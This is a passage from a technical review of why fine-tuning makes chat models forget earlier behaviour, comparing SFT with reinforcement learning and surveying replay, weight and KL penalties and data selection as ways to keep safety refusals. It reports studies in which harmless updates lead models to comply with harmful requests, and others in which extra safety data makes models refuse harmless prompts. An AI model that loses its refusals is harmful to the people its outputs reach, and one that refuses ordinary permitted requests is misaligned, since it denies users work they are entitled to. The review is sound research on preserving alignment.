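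A distribution with several peaks, or modes, can represent a model with several behaviours. Minimising forward KL spreads probability over all the target's modes, because the divergence is large if the model misses one. Minimising reverse KL lets the model concentrate probability on one mode and leave out the rest. Textbooks therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which corresponds to reverse KL, preserves old behaviour better than SFT, which corresponds to forward KL, although the textbook reasoning predicts the opposite.

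### Similar gains, much smaller losses

The experiments used four chat models, two from the Llama 3 family with 1 and 8 billion weights and two from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each run trained a model on one of three tasks: following IFEval-style instructions, answering the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, or playing Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target number. Each model was then tested on the other two tasks, a set of mathematics problems, and two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

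The SFT runs trained on correct replies from the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The reinforcement learning runs mainly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes five replies to a prompt, each correct reply earns a reward of 1, and training favours the replies that score above the group's average. Other runs used REINFORCE, an older method without the comparison to the group. The table gives the gain in accuracy on the target task and the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

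| Model and method | Countdown: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | IFEval: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
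| Qwen-2.5-7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

GRPO's small drops were not just a result of learning less. On Countdown, it gained far more than SFT and lost nothing on average. On IFEval, it gained less than SFT, so that comparison is less clear.

AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, comes closer to measuring what preference training teaches. It counts how often a judge prefers a model's reply to GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before further training. Its win rate fell to 23.5% after SFT on IFEval, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. After reinforcement learning on the same tasks, it was between 41.2% and 43.1%. The zero win rate suggests that the Countdown model had stopped giving usable answers to ordinary requests. Its owner would notice that at once, but could easily miss weaker refusals.

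The drops in the table are averages, so a loss on the two safety datasets could be hidden by gains elsewhere.

### A simulation with two modes

To explain the result, Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple curve. Their target distribution had a large peak at −3 for old behaviour, holding 75% of the probability, and a small peak at 3.5 for the new task. They measured forgetting, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the overlap lost with the old peak once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. The training samples came only from the new peak in SFT's direction and from the model in the reverse direction.

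When the model had a single peak, the textbook intuition held. The peak had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one, and the drop was 0.64 for forward KL and 0.70 for reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, reverse KL moved the smaller one from 0.5 to 3.5 and left the larger one almost unchanged. Forward KL took probability away from the larger peak, causing a drop of 0.12. It also needed a learning rate 15 times as high, because at reverse KL's rate it never reached the new peak.

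The two-peak version is more realistic because a chat model has many behaviours, but it starts with a spare peak quite close to the new task. When the researchers moved the new task further away, reverse KL also began to forget. The simulation also has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, as they do in objective undoing. It explains less about why training on Countdown would affect a conversation about something else.

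Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak picture into theorems. If the peaks do not overlap and the model gives the old one a share $b$ of its probability, the forward KL from the new data to the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_b) = \log\frac{1}{1-b} + \text{a term without } b$$

With $b = 0.75$ the first term is 1.39 nats, and it reaches zero only when $b = 0$. Training on new data alone therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model represents it perfectly. The reverse KL they analyse is smallest when $b$ equals the old behaviour's share in the target, so the old behaviour survives.

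However, the target of that reverse KL already includes the old behaviour. According to the same paper's formulas, forward KL towards that target would preserve it equally well. Forward KL covers all the modes of its target, but the textbook intuition fails for SFT because the target there is the new data, which doesn't include the old behaviour. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the target $\pi^*$ is a reweighted version of the reference model, so it includes the old behaviour.

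### Fresh samples matter more than the penalty

The on-policy data is the likeliest cause of the protection. The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain it, even though the penalty is what brings the reference model into $\pi^*$. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty, and gains and drops were about the same except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. The comparison with a group's average doesn't explain the protection either, because models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks that comparison, also forgot little.

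They also tested how recently the training data must have been generated. SFT for two epochs (passes through the data) on correct replies from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting. In another version, the current model wrote a new set of replies at the start of each epoch. For the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. SFT on replies saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. An owner may therefore get most of the benefit without generating text at every step.

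*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed a model's own replies to earlier tasks into SFT on new ones. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this reduced forgetting by 42–46% compared with ordinary replay, at a replay budget of 1%.

### Does the size of the shift predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general rule. They claim that forgetting depends on how far an update moves the model's replies on the new task, measured as the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the updated model $\pi$:

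$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

This would be useful to a model's owner, who could calculate it without testing the old behaviour. On this account, on-policy training causes less forgetting because it reaches a solution close to the starting model.

Suppose a model answers a sum with "4" 50% of the time, "four" 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 40%. Keeping only its correct answers gives 83% "4" and 17% "four". The KL divergence from this new distribution to the old one is 0.51 nats, the least possible for a model that is always right. SFT on a teacher's answers that always use "four" produces an equally accurate model, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeatedly sampling, discarding wrong answers and refitting leads to the correct model closest to the original, even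 without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that each refit is almost exact and that the model belongs to a mathematically convenient family that excludes neural networks. It also uses the divergence from the new model to the old one, while their rule uses the divergence from the old model to the new one.

In the language-model experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either reinforcement learning or SFT. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on six general benchmarks, including IFEval, stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights had the same trade-off under SFT on chemistry. None of the benchmarks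 tested refusals.

To study the cause, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so an image of a 6 could correctly be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and reinforcement learning, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

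Two further tests support the rule. In the small network, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, they compared four training methods that differed in whether they used on-policy data and whether they penalised wrong answers. Only the on-policy data clearly reduced forgetting.

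The labels in the first of these tests amount to the starting model's own distribution, restricted to correct answers. A chat model training on its own correct replies has the same target, yet Chen and colleagues found that this caused substantial forgetting. The results probably differ because the small network has only ten possible outputs, so its training labels represent the whole distribution well. A chat model that trains twice on a few saved replies per prompt instead learns those particular replies. The KL divergence was indeed large for the 1-billion-weight Llama trained on MMLU, at 39.3 after training on its own saved replies, compared with 4.1 after GRPO.

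The rule is less reliable beyond this broad contrast. The same Llama model moved further with SFT on another model's replies, to 48.4, but lost less on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6). Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all the runs they compared, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the rule on updates that teach new knowledge, the case closest to training on a company's documents. On one dataset, larger divergence came with more forgetting on IFEval and mathematics, but on the other, BioASQ, it came with less forgetting on IFEval. Each correlation used only six runs, so the results are not very informative.

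In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. The second model diverged more from the original than the first did, but kept more of the original's abilities. They suggest that forgetting depends on how much of the original computation survives. To measure this, they searched each model for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that its answers to chemistry questions depended on. After two epochs, SFT had kept 59.0% of the heads identified in the original model, and reinforcement learning had kept 72.5%.

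Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while the rule by Shenfeld and colleagues concerns KL divergence on the new task, so the study doesn't test that rule directly. The heads are also those used for chemistry, so their survival is little evidence about other abilities. The overlap is less impressive than it looks, because each set contained around half of all the heads in the model. A random set of the same size would have included about 46% of the original heads for SFT and 51% for reinforcement learning. The study is still a reason not to treat low KL divergence as proof that old behaviour has been preserved.

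### Learning rate as a rival explanation

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in more than the source of their training text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the source by training small models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on text written either by the teacher or by the small model. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

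The source of the training text made little difference to forgetting. In the main experiments, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, whatever the source. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison on Countdown, the off-policy models forgot slightly less in nearly every case. With forward KL, the lower rate barely reduced accuracy on the new task, unlike in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where SFT learned the new task less well at a lower rate.

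But learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama at 0.000005, half the lower of the two rates Piskorz and colleagues used, and SFT still lowered its performance by up to 38.5 points.

The two findings may be compatible. In the study by Piskorz and colleagues, an outside teacher set the target for every token, even when the small model had written the text. In reinforcement learning, the model's own probabilities also shape the target. Training on the model's own text may therefore reduce forgetting only when the target is also close to the model's own probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since its teacher was a version of the model itself, and on-policy training caused less forgetting than SFT on that teacher's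 successful answers. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly by varying the source of the text and the distance of the target separately.

### What makes outside text harmful

If forgetting comes from training on text the model is unlikely to produce, some tokens should cause more of it than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* attributes forgetting to the "confident conflicts" described earlier, where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the text contains another. Such tokens are rare in on-policy data because that data is sampled from the model's own probabilities. A token with a probability of 1% appears in about 1% of the model's samples at that point, but a company's manual may use it every time.

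In a pilot experiment, the researchers ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token). This almost eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. Their full method keeps all the tokens but weights each one by the entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \tilde{H}_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

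$H_t^{\text{top-20}}$ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. If those 20 are equally likely, the weight is 1 and the loss is unchanged. If the model gives 99% probability to one token and 1% to the token in the text, the weight is about 0.02, and the loss for the token in the text shrinks from 4.6 nats to 0.09.

The table gives average scores before training, after ordinary SFT and after the weighted version. The general tests are MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronoun understanding.

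| Model and training data | Target task: before / SFT / weighted | General tests: before / SFT / weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 / 73.6 / 73.7 | 86.1 / 81.3 / 84.5 |
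| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 / 61.4 / 60.8 | 81.1 / 74.8 / 77.5 |

The 32-billion-weight model is the best evidence, because it learned a great deal and still lost only 1.1 points on the general tests. The three runs with 4 billion weights gained about one point or less on the target task under either method, so there was little learning to preserve. Completely ignoring the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy was too strict, and left Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 65.6 on mathematics, below its score before training.

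The method cannot distinguish a habit worth keeping from a mistake. According to the paper itself, it makes outdated facts harder to correct and protects confident errors. A company could use it to add a product absent from the model's training data, but it would make an old price the model had learned well harder to replace.

Outside text can also do harm when every answer in it is correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show this in a linear model whose answers are single tokens. There are two possible answers, such as yes and no, and several wordings of each. The model picks the wording with the highest score, which is the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the style. It therefore says yes when

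$$\langle \Delta\alpha, x\rangle + \max_{a \in \text{yes}} \langle \beta_a, x\rangle - \max_{a \in \text{no}} \langle \beta_a, x\rangle > 0$$

where $x$ represents the prompt, $\Delta\alpha$ the learned difference between yes and no, and $\beta_a$ the preference for wording $a$. Suppose the first term is −1, so the correct answer is no. If the teacher always used one favourite wording for yes but varied its wording for no, SFT may have raised the second term to 1.5 and the third only to 0.2. The sum is then 0.3, and the model gives the wrong answer because it has learned a style.

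Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness gives the model no reason to prefer one wording. Liang and colleagues prove that if the model starts without such a preference, exact training of this kind leaves it without one and keeps its answers on the old task correct. SFT introduces errors on the old task for some period of training, though they eventually vanish if SFT continues with small enough steps. In their simulations, the gap between the two methods disappeared when the teacher had no favourite wordings. Unlike the model in the proof, real chat models have favourite wordings and internal representations that change during training. The mechanism may still explain why harmless examples with unusually terse answers weakened refusals in earlier work by Bach and colleagues.

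### What on-policy training does not solve

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model has written, which, as Shenfeld and colleagues note, limits learning to outputs that already have a non-negligible probability. They count this as a reason for the small shifts, but it is also an obstacle to teaching new facts.

Suppose a company wants its model to know the internal name of a project, and the model would guess that name once in 10,000 replies. If the company sampled 64 replies per prompt, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, about 0.6% of these groups would contain the right name. In every other group, all replies score zero, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Similarly, in the linear model of Liang and colleagues, reinforcement learning and SFT move the choice of answer to any one prompt in the same direction, but the reinforcement learning step is smaller,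 equal to the SFT step multiplied by the probability that the model already gives the right answer.

The gains on MMLU in the first table are consistent with this. Each question has four options, so even random guessing produces correct answers a quarter of the time, and training can reinforce them. A company's documents don't come with answer options, so next-token training remains the usual way to teach their content.

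On-policy training can also weaken refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. All copies then went through the same SFT, which trained them to refuse, and ended up refusing at about the same rate. Each copy then received a harmless update, either DPO on 60,000 public comparisons that reward helpfulness or GRPO on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The table shows by how many percentage points each update reduced the refusal rate.

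| Update and test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, three tests combined | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO, AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| DPO, unsafe prompts from XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| GRPO on arithmetic, three tests combined | 16.9 | 6.1 |

DPO is a form of preference training, yet here it removed much of the refusal behaviour that SFT had taught. The training was off-policy because it used a fixed dataset of comparisons. Preference training protects only the preferences represented in its data, and these comparisons rewarded helpfulness without testing safety.

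Safety text helped only when it came last. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered refusal on AdvBench by 2.6 points when the safety text followed a stretch of web text, and by 12.7 points when the safety text came first. The benefit shrank with longer pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 after 4 trillion, and the model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests. Adding safety text is therefore not yet a practical remedy for full-size models.

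The GRPO result is harder to reconcile with the near-zero drops that Chen and colleagues measured. The run was on-policy and had a KL penalty, and the arithmetic task did not favour compliance with harmful requests. Unlike the models Chen and colleagues tested, the OLMo models began with almost no ability at the task. Reaching about 59% accuracy may have required a larger change, as reaching the distant peak did in the simulation. The OLMo models were also small and had learned to refuse only from SFT. Some of Chen and colleagues' runs could also have lost refusals without this showing in the average drop they reported.

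## Protecting the behaviour while the model is being updated

An owner who relies on next-token training needs to protect the old behaviour by other means, such as mixing in examples of it, keeping the model close to its aligned checkpoint, or choosing the new examples more carefully. A developer who also controls the preference training can prepare the model for later updates.

### Replaying old examples

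Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. OpenAI used it on InstructGPT in the opposite direction, to protect what the model had learned in pretraining from the preference training that followed. The objective, which *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out, adds a next-token term to the one for reinforcement learning:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

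Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the added term. Ouyang and colleagues called this version PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary PPO.

An owner updating an aligned checkpoint has the reverse problem, and can add the loss on examples of the old behaviour to the loss on the new data:

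$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \gamma\, L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

In the earlier two-weight model, the second term favours moving from $(3, 0)$ to $(5, -2)$ rather than to $(3, -2)$, because $(5, -2)$ keeps the model cautious on the risky prompt.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made it much safer without lowering its scores on general tests. The wording of the examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse requests phrased as instructions. But LLaMA had no safety training to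 lose, so these experiments show how to teach refusals during fine-tuning, not how to preserve existing ones.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) tested something closer to an ordinary update, training chat models with 3 billion weights on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry material. Harmful compliance on direct requests from the public JailbreakBench test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. With 3,000 safety examples from the models' earlier SFT mixed in, it was about 2% for every model. Some models had seen passages about good values throughout pretraining, but this did not clearly protect their refusals. All the models had learned to refuse from SFT, so the result may not carry over to larger models with preference training.

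Replay protects only what the replayed examples contain. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the researchers had to write the start of each answer for them. Safety examples do not directly address that kind of loss. General chat data might, though it did not fully protect instruction following when Thinking Machines mixed it with documents for Qwen3-8B. Replay also cannot fully preserve a behaviour that the new data contradicts, because the model's behaviour ends up somewhere between what the replayed data and the new data teach.

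Choosing safety examples carefully may help when only a few are available. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained Llama 2 7B, apparently the base model. Adding refusals of harmful requests improved safety more than adding safe answers to such requests or any replies to harmless ones. The researchers then compared random safety examples with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that received an unsafe reply.

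| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals, spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Choosing safety examples carefully helped most with 100 or 150 examples, but 500 random examples worked better than 250 chosen ones. The paper's headline result is that 100 refusals, chosen for their similarity to known harmful material, reduced harmfulness by 41% compared with using no safety examples. Using 100 random examples reduced it by 22%. The 100 examples were 0.5% of the data, not the 0.05% given in the abstract.

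Too many refusals in the training mix can make a model overcautious. Pham and colleagues found that adding many safety examples made models reject harmless requests. When Bianchi and colleagues included 2,000 safety examples, their model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. They suspect that their data had too few prompts like these. A model's owner could therefore include some of these prompts, with helpful answers, in the training mix, and should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

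Old examples can also constrain each training step directly. A method called A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) compares the gradient $g$ of the new loss with the gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ on a sample of stored examples. If a step against $g$ would raise the old loss, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}\, g_{\text{old}} \qquad \text{when } g \cdot g_{\text{old}} < 0$$

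Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat using a publicly available safety dataset. After ordinary training on Dolly, harmful compliance was 16.0%. Random replay lowered it to 4.8%, and A-GEM to 0.6%. However, A-GEM lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 4.5 to 3.8, while replay left it at 4.3. A-GEM also made the model less willing to answer harmless prompts.

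### Penalties on weights and outputs

Replay limits the loss on old examples. The other strategy that Chen and colleagues analyse in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs* is to keep the weights near the aligned checkpoint. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this with a penalty on each weight:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

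Here $\theta^*$ is the aligned checkpoint and $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight $i$, calculated from old replies, so the penalty is greatest for changing the weights that most affect those replies. The owner needs old examples only once, to calculate $F_i$, but has to store two extra numbers for every weight during training. Setting every $F_i$ to 1 gives an ordinary L2 penalty, which needs no old examples.

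The small model shows a weakness of both penalties, which is that they protect some of the old behaviour by making the model learn less of the new behaviour. For the risky prompt, $(1, 1)$, the two weights have equal Fisher information, so EWC penalises $\Delta w_1^2 + \Delta w_2^2$. The new data pushes $w_2$ down, and nothing pushes $w_1$ up to compensate. If the penalty stops $w_2$ at −1, caution on the risky prompt stays at 88%, but caution on ordinary prompts falls only to 27%, whereas fitting the new data requires 12%.

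The full Fisher matrix would penalise $(\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)^2$ instead, which is zero at the ideal weights $(5, -2)$. EWC leaves out these interactions between weights because a model with a billion weights would need a matrix with a billion billion entries.

A KL penalty acts on the model's outputs. One common form is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new data}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

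A penalty for diverging from the aligned checkpoint's outputs requires no old examples, but the owner has to run that checkpoint alongside the model during training. On the new data's prompts, the penalty discourages the changes the owner wants. It has no direct effect on replies to dangerous requests, because those requests are not in the new data. If the owner had a collection of such requests, applying the penalty to them would be a form of replay, with the aligned checkpoint supplying the replies.

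Bach and colleagues compared several methods while training three chat models first on Dolly, then on school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Every run used LoRA. The table gives the rate of compliance with harmful AdvBench requests, then accuracy on the new tasks, both as percentages averaged over the training stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
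| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 / 61.0 | 43.6 / 46.4 | 17.8 / 54.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 / 59.5 | 40.2 / 46.2 | 14.1 / 55.0 |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 16.5 / 55.7 | 23.3 / 47.9 | 6.8 / 58.8 |

The KL penalty barely changed harmful compliance and did not prevent the loss of refusals, even though Shenfeld and colleagues had found that this kind of divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. The penalty may have been too weak, since it did not reduce accuracy on the new tasks either.

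EWC halved harmful compliance for Qwen2.5 but did little for Llama. On HarmBench, a broader test that includes jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals), Llama's compliance was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% without it. This is the only test that supports the paper's statement that EWC made Llama less safe. EWC can protect refusals only if its Fisher information comes from refusals, but Bach and colleagues describe it as protecting weights that matter for tasks.

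Orthogonal LoRA trains each task's added matrices at right angles to those of earlier tasks, so they interfere less. It protected refusals better than either penalty, but lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by more than three points and made the model forget more of the earlier tasks.

The plain L2 penalty did worst. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, it lowered harmful compliance after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 14.4% and made no difference after Alpaca. It also reduced MT-Bench scores by 0.7 and 0.9.

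### Learning rate, batch size and LoRA

An owner can also adjust the training settings to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, without changing the loss function. Kim and colleagues argue that when fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe, the cause is often poor settings more than any inherent trade-off. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples per training step and the number of passes through the data. The table compares ordinary settings with the best ones they found for models trained on Dolly.

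| Model | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 → 4.6 | 57.5 → 48.9 | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 13.3 | 83.1 → 66.7 | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0 → 18.3 | 80.0 → 65.7 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Better settings clearly help, but Qwen and Phi still complied with 13% and 18% of plain harmful requests, and most jailbreaks still worked on them. Some of those jailbreaks may have worked before the update too, since the comparison does not include the aligned checkpoints. The better settings also made all three models less likely to answer harmless prompts, so part of the improvement comes from refusing more often in general.

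A more basic problem is that the researchers used MT-Bench to measure what the models had learned. MT-Bench tests general conversation, which a chat model can already do before training on Dolly, so a model that learned nothing from Dolly would keep its original score. Gentler settings may therefore have protected refusals partly by teaching the model less, as a lower learning rate did in Chen and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning and SFT.

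Like Cao and colleagues' study, the paper also contains evidence that the data matters a great deal. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from Orca produced no harmful compliance, and fine-tuning on 50,000 produced 0.2%. Optimiser settings probably determine how much damage a given dataset does, but the amount of damage to prevent varies between datasets.

LoRA reduced harmful compliance to 3.7% in the same Dolly experiment. But in Cao and colleagues' study, most of the models whose refusals weakened had been trained with LoRA, and BERT forgot little with LoRA but also learned poorly. LoRA is a reasonable default, but it doesn't replace testing the updated model.

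Small differences between settings are also hard to trust. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that safety results can vary surprisingly with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. An owner searching for good settings therefore needs to test safety under each one, preferably with several random seeds.

Kim and colleagues' own remedy is to keep a moving average of the weights:

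$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\, \bar\theta_{t-1} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta_t$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, harmful compliance after training on Dolly was 2.7%, and the MT-Bench score was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that the average retains knowledge from the original weights. But by this formula, the original weights' share of the average shrinks to a quarter of its previous value at every step, and is below one in a million after ten steps. If each step started from the averaged weights, the formula would only make the steps a quarter smaller. Neither version would preserve much of the aligned checkpoint through a long update, so the good result needs another explanation.

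### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

An owner without any safety data can still choose which new examples to use. Bach and colleagues had found that harmless examples with large gradients weakened refusals most, and they turned this into a method. For each batch, it discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, about a third of them. It then calculates the size of the gradient for each remaining example,

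$$G_i = \big\|\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta)\big\|_2$$

and trains on those closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the batch. The extra calculations add 51% to the cost of training. The table uses the same tasks and measures as their earlier comparison.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
| Random fifth | 31.1 / 58.9 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 11.8 / 55.0 |
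| Fifth with middling gradients | 10.2 / 60.9 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 58.1 |
| Fifth with the smallest gradients | 8.4 / 60.1 | 13.3 / 44.5 | 3.0 / 56.3 |

Training on a random fifth of the data reduces harmful compliance, so it is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, choosing examples with medium-sized gradients cut harmful compliance by between two-fifths and two-thirds. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusals best, but the models learned slightly less. Model owners may not have to discard so much data, though. With Qwen3, keeping 60% of each batch gave 6.6% harmful compliance, compared with 6.0% when keeping a fifth.

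Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a certain size, lowered Qwen2.5's harmful compliance only to 31.2%. It reduces how far a disruptive example moves the model's weights but doesn't change the direction. The Adam optimiser also rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, which may cancel much of the clipping.

A small gradient usually means that the model already assigns the text a high probability. Selecting examples with small gradients therefore makes the new data more like on-policy data. It also has a similar drawback, because examples containing a company's internal project names and unusual procedures would have low probability, produce large gradients and be among the first removed. The benchmarks in these experiments mostly test skills that chat models already have, so they do not show how well the method works for new facts.

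*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* down-weights single tokens, which at least keeps the rest of each example. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how far training pushes the weights in directions the paper associates with danger, and uses this to score examples. This measures the risk to refusals more directly than gradient size does, provided the directions are right.

### Preparing the model before the update

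All these methods depend on the person doing the update. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the preference training so that its results survive ordinary fine-tuning later. Their method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), maximises the reward that would remain after the worst update within a certain distance:

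$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \min_{Q:\; \mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{KL}(Q \| \pi) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim Q}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

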